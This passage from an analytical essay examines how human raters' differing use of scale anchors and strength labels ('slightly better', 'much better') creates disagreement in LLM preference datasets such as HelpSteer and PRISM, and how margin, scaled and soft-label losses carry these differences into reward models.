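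The two raters gave the same score 52.2% of the time, differed by one point 30.7% of the time, and differed by more than that 17.1% of the time. If they had scored at random, with all five scores equally likely, they would have matched 20% of the time and been within one point 52% of the time. They did far better than that, but they still gave different scores to nearly half of the answers, despite having a rubric, training and an example of the top score.

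A difference in thresholds would most often produce a one-point gap, but such gaps can also occur without one. In the threshold model, Ana's thresholds never moved, yet she repeated her own score only about 56% of the time for a response near one of them. Son and colleagues suspected that larger gaps came from negligence or lost concentration, because these often involved people who had given many answers the same score in very little time, or who had taken more than 1,000 seconds over one answer, compared with an average of about 150. They excluded gaps of two points or more from the final dataset.

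Raters agreed most on the lowest score, and agreement fell steadily as scores rose. This may be partly because the reference answer shows what a 5 looks like but not how much worse an answer can be and still get a 5. Some bad answers are also easy to recognise. A few models switched to English in the middle of a Korean sentence, which is a fault under any reading of the anchors. If low scores were more common than high ones, two raters would also match on them more often by chance, which may explain part of the pattern.

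### The same response scored twice

Neither of these projects reports how well people agree with themselves. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains some evidence on this, though it wasn't designed for that purpose. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to chat with 21 language models on topics of their own choice. Participants rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it, so that earlier numbers wouldn't influence later ones. Kirk and colleagues wanted subjective opinions, so they gave no guidelines on what makes a response good. They accept that such scores contain some noise and are harder to compare between people than rankings are.

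Participants rated answers to their own prompts, so two people rarely scored the same response. Some people did see the same response twice, usually because they had typed something short and common. Ghafouri and colleagues found 136 cases in which one person gave nearly identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. In 44 of these, the prompt, response and model were exactly the same, and the scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. The researchers sorted these cases into four types.

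| Type | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | A polite reply to "thank you" | 100, 50 |
| Opinion formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Confusion or inattention | 4 | The model repeats the user's sentence word for word | 91, 50 |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 | The model agrees with a political statement | 63, 85 |

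Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases for their large gaps, so the cases don't show how often people contradict themselves. The wider counts in the same paper don't settle the question either. In one table, 19.9% of 683 similar pairs in PRISM are classed as inconsistent. In another, which uses the same similarity cut-off, the figure is 54.9% of 43,933 pairs, but this count may include different responses to the same prompt, which people have good reason to score differently.

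The sorting is also a matter of judgement, as Ghafouri and colleagues say. They assigned a case to the first type largely when they couldn't think of any preference a person might have about the exchange, so it is unsurprising that all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges ended up there.

None of the four types covers a change in how the rater reads the endpoints, yet this could explain some of the cases. When scoring the polite reply to "thank you", the rater might on one occasion take "Perfect" to mean that nothing is wrong with the reply, and give it 100. On another, the rater might take "Perfect" to mean outstanding, and give a routine courtesy a score in the middle. The rater could have held the same opinion of the reply both times. A change in reading can't explain a score of 91 for a model that merely repeats the user's words. That score looks like inattention.

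Some of the repeats may also come from the same occasion. After the first turn of a conversation, PRISM showed participants two responses from the same model, which could be identical for a simple prompt. Participants who scored identical responses differently may have assumed that the two had to differ. They had not changed their minds over time, since they saw both responses side by side.

### Different wording, same request

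Ghafouri and colleagues also used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, but the dataset includes three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged to ask for the same thing in different words. A person's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time.

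| Pair of prompts | Average ratings | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

One person scored one reactor prompt 100 and the other 0. But the group's average also differed by 15 points between the two, so many raters probably saw a difference in harm that the researchers had not. The averages for the app prompts were almost equal because large individual gaps in both directions cancelled out, as they would if people were unsure. The Goldman Sachs prompts were so harmless that nearly everyone scored them close to the lower endpoint, which left little room for a gap.

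Each of the three comparisons is between two ratings by the same person, using the same scale and anchors, so large gaps can't come from one rater being stricter than another. At least some of the inconsistency in human ratings would therefore remain even if everyone read the labels alike.

### Do inconsistent raters judge more leniently?

The most striking claim in the 2026 paper is that inconsistency pushes harm ratings in one direction. To measure inconsistency without repeated items, Ghafouri and colleagues had three language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each person and each theme with at least five rated prompts, they then calculated

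inconsistency = (variance of the person's ratings within the theme) / (average variance of equally large random sets of the person's ratings)

A value near 1 means that a person's ratings within a theme vary as much as ratings picked at random. Most people scored below 1. The measure assumes that someone with stable views gives similar ratings to prompts on the same theme, but this isn't always true. For example, a question about how schools store grades and a request for a named child's records both concern privacy, but a careful rater would score them far apart.

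People whose inconsistency was below the median rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful than the rest did. Across all raters, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. In their abstract, Ghafouri and colleagues describe the 13 points as the shift in mean ratings from filtering out inconsistent people, but in the analysis, it is only the gap between the two halves of the group. The overall mean lies about midway between the halves, so removing the less consistent half would raise it by only about 6.6 points.

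The paper also reports that filtering changes the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts. In the detailed results, a simulation repeatedly drew five people per prompt and counted any rating above 50 as a vote for "harmful". Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. It isn't clear how the 18.6% follows from these counts. When one half of the group rates everything 13 points higher, some prompts near 50 can be expected to change verdict, whatever the reason for the gap.

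Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgements lean towards permissiveness, but the way people use the scale could also explain their result. Dividing by a person's own overall variance cancels out a constant shift or an even stretching of the scale, but not crowding at an endpoint. Suppose two raters, Dana and Erik, hold the same fixed opinions about 20 prompts in four themes. Both judge the harm levels to be 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 in each of three themes, and 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 in the fourth. Dana reports these levels unchanged. Erik takes the top anchor to mean something less extreme than Dana does, so he doubles every number and caps the result at 100.

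| Rater | Average rating | Inconsistency, each harmful theme | Inconsistency, mild theme | Average inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 57.5 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Erik | 85 | 0 | 1.09 | 0.27 |

Erik appears harsher and more consistent than Dana, although they agree about every prompt and neither ever wavers. This result depends on the mix of prompts. With two harmful themes and two mild ones, Erik appears less consistent than Dana. Crowding at the top of the scale therefore might not explain the real correlation, but the measure doesn't rule it out. If crowding does contribute, the stricter raters' consistency is partly an effect of where they place the top of the scale.

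Inconsistency also depended more on the topic than on the person. In a statistical model of the PluriHarms ratings, differences between topics accounted for about half of the unexplained variance in inconsistency, and stable differences between people for only about a ninth. Age, education, politics and personality measures barely predicted inconsistency. A developer who removes inconsistent people is therefore addressing a much smaller source of inconsistency than the topic. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by their measures would improve a reward model.

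### How much of the disagreement comes from anchors

When two people score a response differently, they may read the anchors differently, hold different opinions of the response, or differ only through momentary noise such as a skipped sentence. If these three sources are independent and the scores behave like points on an interval scale, the average squared difference between two people's scores is

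2 × (variance from scale use + variance from opinion + variance from noise)

For one person who scores the same response twice, only the noise remains:

2 × (variance from noise)

Suppose the average squared difference is 1.0 between two people's scores and 0.6 between one person's repeated scores. Noise then accounts for 60% of the disagreement, and stable differences in how people read the anchors account for at most 40%. Their share is probably smaller, because the 40% also includes differences of opinion. To separate the two, researchers also need many responses that the same people have all scored.

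This calculation needs both kinds of data, and none of the projects collected both systematically.

| Project | Several people scored the same text | One person scored the same text twice |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, product reviews | Yes, ten per format | None reported |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Yes, three to five | None reported |
| Son and colleagues, Korean answers | Yes, two | None reported |
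| Kirk and colleagues, PRISM | Only by coincidence | Only by coincidence |
| PluriHarms | Yes, about 100 | No, only similar prompts |

HelpSteer2 also makes it hard to compare raters' thresholds, because any two of its roughly 1,000 raters seldom scored the same responses. PluriHarms comes closest to what is needed, because nearly all its raters scored the same prompts. Their severity could be estimated, but the dataset has no exact repeats, so their noise can't be measured cleanly.

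Even complete data of this kind would not show changes in how one person reads a label. A rater who has just seen several excellent responses may use "very good" more sparingly for a while, as the listeners in Cooper and Yamagishi's experiment did with good voices. The formula above counts this shift as noise, although it is a change in what the label means to the rater. The 40% in the example is therefore a ceiling only for readings that don't change.

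The most direct way to test the effect of a scale's labels is to vary them at random, as Tin and colleagues did with the label at the top of a pain scale. None of the studies of text described here did this. Han and colleagues compared formats that differ in more than their wording. In a survey of 15 people, Ghafouri and colleagues changed the question from how much people liked an answer to how much they preferred a response, but the scale ran from 1 to 100 in both versions. Their other variations were in the wording of the prompts that people rated. It is therefore unknown whether PRISM's participants would have scored differently, or more consistently, if the slider had ended at "very good" instead of "Perfect".

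An experiment on this would give two random groups of raters the same responses and instructions, changing only the anchors, and would have everyone score some responses again later. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and estimate that a 5% repeat rate would add $250 to a $5,000 project. As in the pain trial, average scores alone would not be enough to judge the result. For text, the outside measure could be, for example, the number of factual errors in each response, counted by people who never see the scale.

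## "Slightly better" and "much better" in comparisons of two responses

A rater who scores everything too low can still say which of two answers is better. Let s(j) be the severity of rater j, written as an amount taken off the quality of every response. When the rater compares responses A and B, the severity cancels:

(q(A) − s(j)) − (q(B) − s(j)) = q(A) − q(B)

If Ana and Ben only had to name the better of two responses, they would therefore pick the same winner, apart from noise. But on many forms, raters also have to say how much better the winner is, or can answer "about the same". In both cases, raters have to decide what size of difference each label stands for, and they decide this differently.

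### Thresholds on a difference

A form with six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", has five thresholds. The middle one separates the options where Response 1 is better from those where Response 2 is better, so it should be at zero. The other four depend on how the rater reads "slightly" and "much". Adding an "about the same" option splits the middle threshold in two.

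Suppose Ana calls two responses "about the same" if they differ by less than 0.2 units of quality. She moves from "slightly better" to "better" at 0.8 and to "much better" at 2. Ben saves strong words for large differences, and his thresholds are 0.5, 1.2 and 3.

| Difference in quality | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Slightly better | About the same |
| 1.0 | Better | Slightly better |
| 2.2 | Much better | Better |

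Two raters with different thresholds for "slightly better" and "much better" can see the same differences between responses but never choose the same label. Comparing responses also doesn't correct for a rater who stretches the scale, because subtracting one score from the other removes a constant added to both but not a multiplier applied to both. If every difference seems twice as large to one rater as to another, the first will use stronger labels even if both have the same thresholds.

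With a tie option, even the choice of a winner depends on a threshold. In 1967 Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model to allow for ties. If d is the difference in reward between A and B, and c is the tie threshold, then

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d − c)))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(d + c))

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. For two equally good responses, a rater with c at 0.2 reports a tie about 10% of the time, while a rater with c at 1 does so about 46% of the time. The number of ties in a dataset therefore partly reflects who the raters were. Leaving ties out doesn't solve the problem. If A is better by 1 unit, it wins 75% of the remaining comparisons with the first rater and 81% with the second.

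### Two sets of written definitions

Guidelines can narrow these differences by defining each label. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added comparisons of the responses that raters had scored for HelpSteer2, and published the definitions that raters received. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang and colleagues) kept most of this wording but also tied each label to the gap between the two responses' scores on a 1-to-5 helpfulness scale.

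| Label | Main conditions in HelpSteer2-Preference | Helpfulness gap in HelpSteer3-Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | The difference is minor or a matter of taste, and both responses are equally correct and follow instructions equally well | 0 or 1 |
| Better | One is clearly better but the other is still appropriate, or both are correct and one is clearer or better formatted | 1 or 2 |
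| Much better | Only one is correct, only one follows all the instructions, or they differ greatly in readability | 2 or more |

The numerical ranges for the labels overlap. A gap of 1 fits both "slightly better" and "better", and a gap of 2 fits both "better" and "much better". Only gaps of 0, 3 and 4 correspond to a single label. Two raters can therefore follow the rules and give identical scores but choose different labels.

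Tying labels to scores also lets differences in severity affect the comparison, whereas a plain comparison would have cancelled them. Suppose a severe rater's thresholds for absolute ratings are all 0.8 higher than Ana's (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5). For responses with latent qualities of 1.6 and 0.4, Ana's scores are 5 and 3, a gap of 2, so she may choose "better" or "much better". The severe rater's scores are 4 and 3, a gap of 1, which allows only "slightly better" or "better".

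The definitions in words also leave gaps, because the guidelines define "slightly" in terms of "minor" differences, and raters must still decide what "minor" means. A difference in clarity or formatting can justify any of the three labels, depending on whether the rater considers it minor, ordinary or major.

In both sets of guidelines, "slightly better" also covers both small differences and matters of personal preference. A typo makes only a small difference, but nearly everyone will prefer the clean version. A rater who loves one poem and finds another dull sees a large difference, but if the rater accepts that other readers would disagree, the guidelines suggest "slightly better" because the choice is a matter of taste. The two cases get the same label, even though raters would mostly agree on the winner in the first and might split evenly in the second.

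Wang and colleagues' worked examples for HelpSteer2-Preference don't always make the boundary clearer. The "slightly better" example compares two correct explanations of photosynthesis, and the stated reasons for the preference are that the winner has better style and formatting and gives additional facts. The "better" example compares two short answers about renewable energy, and the winner's only stated advantage is some additional information. Judged by these reasons alone, the winner in the "slightly better" example has the larger advantage. The "much better" example is easier to accept. The prompt asked for a list with lower-case letters as markers, and the losing response used capitals and also claimed that exercise increases the supply of oxygen.

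### What raters do when they can't report a tie

HelpSteer2-Preference, like its successor, had no tie option, because Wang and colleagues wanted to stop raters from avoiding a choice. They found that when two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases, and concluded that comparisons can distinguish responses more finely than scores can.

That is plausible, since a five-point scale puts many unequal responses on the same point. But the guidelines also included a rule to prefer the shorter response if the two were otherwise tied. Raters who followed this rule would agree with each other even if they saw no difference in quality.

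Wang and colleagues averaged only the three most similar labels here too, which could also create agreement. If raters saw no difference and chose "slightly better" for a random response, three raters would all give the same label 25% of the time. With four raters, the three most similar labels would match 62.5% of the time, and with five they would always match, because at least three of the five must choose the same response. The dataset had three to five raters per pair, so part of the 45.5% could come from chance.

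Raters also favoured Response 2, which won 41.6% of the comparisons against 36.5% for Response 1. The gap was widest for "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that raters were more impressed by the response they read last. If the second explanation is right, the middle threshold isn't quite at zero.

### Who gives strong labels

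The mix of overall preference labels varied greatly across the parts of HelpSteer3-Preference. Wang and colleagues found that for general, science and coding prompts, the most common labels were near "better" for one response or the other. For prompts in languages other than English, the most common label was no preference, as in HelpSteer2-Preference. They suggest that one of the two companies supplying raters may have trained its raters, openly or not, to give stronger judgements. Another possibility is that the multilingual prompts were easier, so the responses differed less.

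| Data | Company | Source of prompts | Most common overall labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | ShareGPT | No overall preference |
| HelpSteer3, general and science | Scale AI | WildChat | "Better", either way |
| HelpSteer3, coding | Scale AI | ShareGPT | "Better", either way |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | No overall preference |

Neither explanation accounts for the whole table. Scale AI's raters gave mostly weak or conflicting labels in one project and strong ones in another. Prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users shared, also produced both patterns. The projects had different guidelines and used responses from different models, and coding answers may differ more in quality because some of them fail. A researcher would need to give both companies' raters the same pairs to find out whether they read "much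 better" differently.

Helpfulness gaps also suggest that the meaning of "much better" changed. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 93.4% of strong preferences had a helpfulness gap of 3 or 4, whereas the later guidelines allow "much better" for a gap of 2 or more. A developer who merges the datasets and treats the label as equivalent in both may be mixing two standards.

### How often raters disagree about the winner

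The original labels in HelpSteer2-Preference had a weighted kappa of 0.489. Wang and colleagues then kept the three closest labels for each pair and removed pairs whose remaining labels differed by more than two points, which raised kappa to 0.843. Removing pairs with no overall preference raised it to 0.878. The weighted kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference also comes from filtered labels.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the labels that developers usually remove. In one of their datasets, MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. They could report a tie or say that one response was slightly or significantly better. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was only 0.268. For HelpSteer2, the researchers took the difference between each rater's two helpfulness scores as that rater's preference, and kappa was 0.389.

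A pair counted as diverging if raters disagreed about the winner and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. About 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 were diverging. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other.

These counts depend on how raters read the strength labels. If everyone in a group avoided the word "significantly", none of their disagreements would count as diverging, even if they often chose different winners. The counts also depend on the number of raters. If each rater independently has an 80% chance of choosing A, three raters will disagree about the winner 48% of the time and four raters 59% of the time. The gap between 39% and 24% is therefore weak evidence that the raters in MultiPref had more varied opinions.

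Different readings of "slightly" can't explain why one person chooses A and another chooses B. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of diverging pairs and linked 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2 to the length or level of detail of the responses. In one pair, the user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the answers are 356 and 53 words long. Formatting, unclear prompts and personal taste were also common causes. Errors in the responses, which one rater may notice and another miss, played a part in 14% of cases in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers assigned these causes themselves and agreed only moderately with each other, so the percentages are approximate. Still, they suggest that carelessness doesn't explain all disagreement about which response is better.

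### Confident reward models and divided raters

If raters are evenly split between two responses, a reward model should give the responses similar rewards. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this happens by training reward models on each dataset and applying them to 500 held-out pairs. For MultiPref, they measured confidence as the Bradley-Terry probability that the model gave to the response it scored higher. For a model trained on the majority's choice, this probability averaged 79% on pairs where no rater had opposed the majority and 66% on pairs that most raters had called a tie.

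When raters disagreed about a pair, the models favoured one response about as strongly as when raters agreed. Majority voting partly explains this, because it gives a three-to-one vote and a four-to-nothing vote the same training label. Training on every rater's label preserves the split, and it lowered the model's confidence on agreed pairs to 67%. But the models still could not distinguish the two kinds of pair, and they still clearly favoured one response when raters disagreed. A large difference in reward is therefore poor evidence that raters agreed, or that any of them would have called the winner "much better".

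### The same choice three days later

Raters may disagree with each other partly because each rater's own judgments vary. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, measured this variation. Participants compared a response that drew on stored facts about them with one that didn't, and rated one of the two "much better" or "slightly better", or both "about the same". Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

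| Original label | Same winner on repeat | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The other 32% included changes to "about the same" as well as reversals. A change from "much better" to "slightly better" for the same response counted as choosing the same winner. The study therefore shows how stable people's choices were, but not how stable their thresholds for "much" were.

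Weaker preferences should be less stable even if every rater applied the labels perfectly. If a rater chooses A with probability p on each occasion, the two choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)². Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is 61% for a reward difference of 1 and 79% for a difference of 2. The observed rates fit this pattern, but the sample is very small. If the 75 repeats were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gap in match rates between the two labels would run from about −7 to +37 percentage points. The real uncertainty is probably larger because each person contributed several repeats.

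The researchers tested their models only on pairs where a participant had rated one response "much better", which left 291 of the 673 usable judgements that named a winner. These pairs probably have clearer winners than the rest. But if some participants chose "much better" more readily than others, this choice also gave their opinions more weight. The researchers had also selected pairs in which memory made a substantial difference to the response, so people may be less consistent on ordinary pairs than these figures suggest.

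### Does a strong label predict what others choose?

A strong label would be useful if it showed that other people would probably pick the same winner. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) tested this on HelpSteer3-Preference in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. They set aside one rater's label for a pair of responses. If the other raters all preferred the same response, the researchers averaged the strength of those raters' labels, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better", and checked whether the rater they had set aside chose the same winner.

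| Average strength of the other labels | Labels tested | Same winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Stronger labels predicted more agreement, and the 3.65-point difference was far larger than chance would produce. But the way HelpSteer3-Preference was filtered guarantees the 100% in the lower two rows. The dataset keeps the three closest labels for each pair and drops the pair if those labels span more than two points. If two raters chose "better", coded as 2, a third who preferred the other response would have a label of −1 or lower, at least three points away, so the pair would be dropped. An opposing label can remain only when the other two are both "slightly better".

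The same result would therefore appear even if strong labels predicted nothing in the unfiltered data. They probably do predict something, and the repeated judgements are weak evidence of this, but a proper test needs the labels that the filter removed.

Khorasani and colleagues make a narrower claim, noting that their result applies only when the other raters agree and doesn't show that the labels are equally spaced. Two groups with 100% agreement give no information about the distance between them, because under the Bradley-Terry model, agreement approaches 100% only as the difference between two responses grows without limit.

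Higher agreement wouldn't necessarily mean a larger difference in quality either. Khorasani and colleagues note that the difference might only be large relative to the noise in people's judgements, as with the typo. Conversely, two business plans may differ greatly in quality even if readers can't tell which is better.

### Are comparisons more reliable than ratings?

Researchers often prefer comparisons to ratings, arguing that people find them easier and answer them more consistently. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether the two formats lead to the same winners. It converted people's scores on a scale from 1 to 7 into preferences and compared these with preferences people had given directly. The two sets of preferences differed for about 60% of 500 pairs.

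| Result for the same pair | Share |
|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

So most of the conflict involves ties. If a rater gives both responses a 6, the pair is a tie in the rating format, but the rater may still slightly prefer one and say so when asked to compare them. Opposite winners are a more serious problem, and they occur in about a third of the pairs that have a winner in both formats.

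However, the 60% doesn't show how much of the conflict the change of format caused. Bansal and colleagues also measured how often one person's direct comparison matched the majority of three others, counting a tie on only one side as half a match, and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, agreement between the formats was 63.1% (40.6 + 45.0 / 2). Changing the format therefore produced about as much disagreement as asking another person the same question in the same format.

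In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) controlled for differences between people by having the same raters both score and compare responses. Two of 33 computer science students judged each of 720 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset. They scored each response from 1 to 5 and, at another time, compared the two, choosing one as slightly or much better, or choosing neither.

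| Measure of agreement | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa for scores or strength labels | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Two people give the same result (A, B or tie) | 54% | 59% |
| Weighted kappa for that result | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Comparisons did slightly better at identifying a winner but slightly worse when the strength of the preference also counted, and Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that there is no evidence that preference data are of higher quality. The raw labels in HelpSteer2 also show little difference, with a weighted kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness scores and 0.489 for comparisons. Direct comparison seems to have a larger advantage over subtracting one score from another, which gave Zhang and colleagues 0.389 on the same dataset. Subtraction removes the effect of a rater's severity but combines the noise of two scores. Kappa also depends on the number of options and how often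 people use them, so these gaps should not be read too precisely.

The students also disagreed on mostly different pairs in the two formats. Few of the pairs on which two students strongly disagreed in one format produced strong disagreement in the other, and the correlation between the amounts of disagreement was only 0.2. If the disagreement arose because some pairs were hard to judge, the same pairs should have caused it in both formats.

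When Dsouza and Kovatchev compared each student's ratings with the same student's comparisons, the results matched exactly for 60% of pairs. For another 28%, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, and for the remaining 12% the two formats gave opposite winners. These figures don't isolate the effect of the format, because the students never repeated a task in the same format. In the memory study, people who used an identical form twice chose the same winner only 68% of the time. That study used different materials and people, but its result suggests that much of the mismatch between ratings and comparisons could be inconsistency that would have appeared without any change of format.

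## What differences in scale use do to the reward model

A reward model learns from raters' labels by lowering a loss, a formula that penalises wrong predictions. The slope of the loss, called the gradient, determines how much each example changes the model. Two raters who agree about a pair of responses but choose different labels therefore change the model by different amounts. Over a large dataset, these differences may cancel out or may teach the model something false, depending on the loss and on which raters rated which responses.

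### Absolute ratings and squared error

The usual loss for absolute ratings is

loss = (r − z)²

where r is the model's score for a response and z is the rater's. Over many similar responses, the loss is lowest when r equals their average rating. If rater j's severity takes s(j) off every rating, the model learns

r = q − (average severity of the raters who scored such responses)

When a project assigns responses to raters at random, average severity is about the same for every kind of response, so all rewards drop by about the same amount and the model still ranks responses correctly. Severity does harm when it is correlated with some feature of the responses. Suppose a company has lenient raters score an old model's answers, which are mostly plain paragraphs. Later, raters who are one point stricter score a new model's answers, which are mostly bullet points. The reward model can lower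 its loss by taking a point off for bullet points, even though nobody dislikes them.

Stretched and compressed scales change the gaps between responses' scores. Suppose two answers to one prompt have latent qualities of −0.9 and 0.9. Ana scores them 2 and 4, the rater with the stretched scale gives both a 3, and the rater with the compressed scale gives them a 1 and a 5. From an even mixture of the three raters, the model learns a gap of 2. But if the rater with the stretched scale handles all the legal questions and the one with the compressed scale handles all the recipes, the model learns a gap of 0 for law and 4 for recipes from the same difference in quality.

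### How a strength label enters the loss

For comparisons, let d be the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the rejected one, and let σ be the logistic function. The plain Bradley-Terry loss is −log σ(d), and its gradient has size 1 − σ(d). The strength label does not appear in this loss, but it can determine which pairs are used for training. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta collected four levels of strength for Llama 3, merged the top two and discarded the pairs with the other two. Under that rule, a rater who seldom chooses a label stronger than "slightly better" has almost no influence on the model.

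Other losses use the label directly. For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta added a margin m:

loss = −log σ(d − m)

Afsharrad and colleagues report that Meta tried margins of 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". With a margin m, the gradient has size 1 − σ(d − m), where d is the reward gap. Suppose d is 2. If a rater marks the preferred response "significantly better", the margin is 3 and the gradient is 0.73. If another rater marks it "slightly better", the margin is 1 and the gradient is 0.27. The first label makes the gradient 2.7 times as large, even if both raters saw the same difference between the responses and only their thresholds for the labels differ.

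Wang and colleagues introduced a loss that moves the strength outside the logarithm:

loss = −m log σ(d)

Here m is 3 for "much better", 2 for "better" and 1 for "slightly better". For any given gap between the two responses' scores, a "much better" label pushes the scores apart three times as hard as a "slightly better" one. The paper compares this to showing the model the stronger pairs more often.

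Researchers at Apple instead treated each label as a probability p that the chosen response is better:

loss = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

With four levels, p might be 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. This soft-label loss is lowest when σ(d) equals p, so each label has its own target gap. The target is 2.9 for a p of 0.95 and 1.1 for a p of 0.75. If two raters choose the same winner and the gap is already 2, training on the strongest label from one rater widens the gap, while training on "slightly better" from the other narrows it.

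The table compares the strongest label with "slightly better". The middle columns give the push at a gap of 2, and a positive push widens the gap. The last two columns give the gap at which training settles if 80% of raters prefer one response, 20% prefer the other, and all of them use the same strength label.

| Loss | Push, strongest | Push, "slightly" | Final gap, strongest | Final gap, "slightly" |
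|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Margin | 0.73 | 0.27 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Scaled | 0.36 | 0.12 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Soft labels | 0.07 | −0.13 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Developers tune the size of the training steps for each loss, so comparisons within a row matter more than comparisons between rows. With margins or soft labels, a group that favours strong words gets a gap about twice as large as a group that avoids them, even though the groups are equally divided over the winner.

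Scaling doesn't change the final gap in this example because both sides use the same label, but it does when the labels differ. If Ana calls response A "much better" and Ben calls response B "slightly better", the loss gives Ana's judgment three times the weight of Ben's, and training ends with a gap of 1.1 in favour of A, instead of the 0 it would reach with equal labels. Ana may have had a stronger opinion than Ben, or she may use strong labels for everything.

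### Which loss works best in practice

Wang and colleagues tested these losses on the same prompts and responses, starting from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They scored the resulting models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model should give the better of two responses the higher reward.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
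| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression first, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

They conclude that using all the information in the labels, including strength, matters more than the choice between ratings and comparisons. The margin loss fits this conclusion poorly, since it also uses the strength labels but did no better than the plain loss. One possible reason is that a margin, unlike scaling, requires a minimum gap for each label, in units that someone has to choose in advance.

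The advantage of scaling also nearly disappeared when the researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on the comparisons with the same losses but no separate reward model. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, the plain, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with uncertainties of nearly three points. Khorasani and colleagues also compared DPO with and without margins, using an automatic judge to pick the winners. A small model trained with margins won 50.6% of 800 comparisons against one trained without them, and a larger model won 54.8%.

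All of this work used the filtered HelpSteer labels, which average the ratings of several raters. Averaging reduces the differences between individual raters before any loss is computed, so one rater's thresholds should have a larger effect in datasets with a single label per pair.

### When the differences cancel

In the earlier margin loss example, raters split 80 to 20. If half of them, chosen at random, always use the strongest label and the rest always use "slightly better", training settles at a reward gap of 3.4 on every topic. If the two kinds of rater work on different topics, the gap is 4.1 on topics rated with the strongest label and 2.2 on topics rated "slightly better".

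Adding raters reduces the error only when differences in severity are random. If severity varies between raters with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the average severity of 100 randomly chosen raters will typically be off by about 0.05 points. But if one company's raters all learned to score half a point lower, the error on the topics they rate stays at half a point, however many raters the company adds.

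Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove a result that helps to sort harmless differences from harmful ones. Two reward functions rank all possible language models the same way if and only if

r₁(x, y) = a × r₂(x, y) + b(x)

for every prompt x and response y, with a positive. The offset b can differ from prompt to prompt, but the multiplier a must be the same for all prompts. If raters for one topic are stricter by a constant amount, this adds a different b for that topic and does no harm, because training compares responses to the same prompt. If they stretch or compress the scale, the topic gets its own multiplier. Improvements there then count for too little or too much whenever training has to weigh one topic against another.

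The offset does matter when a developer uses rewards as absolute scores. Wang and colleagues recommend regression models for selecting training examples above a fixed score. If the cut-off were 3 out of 4 and the raters for one topic were strict, the filter would remove good answers on that topic.

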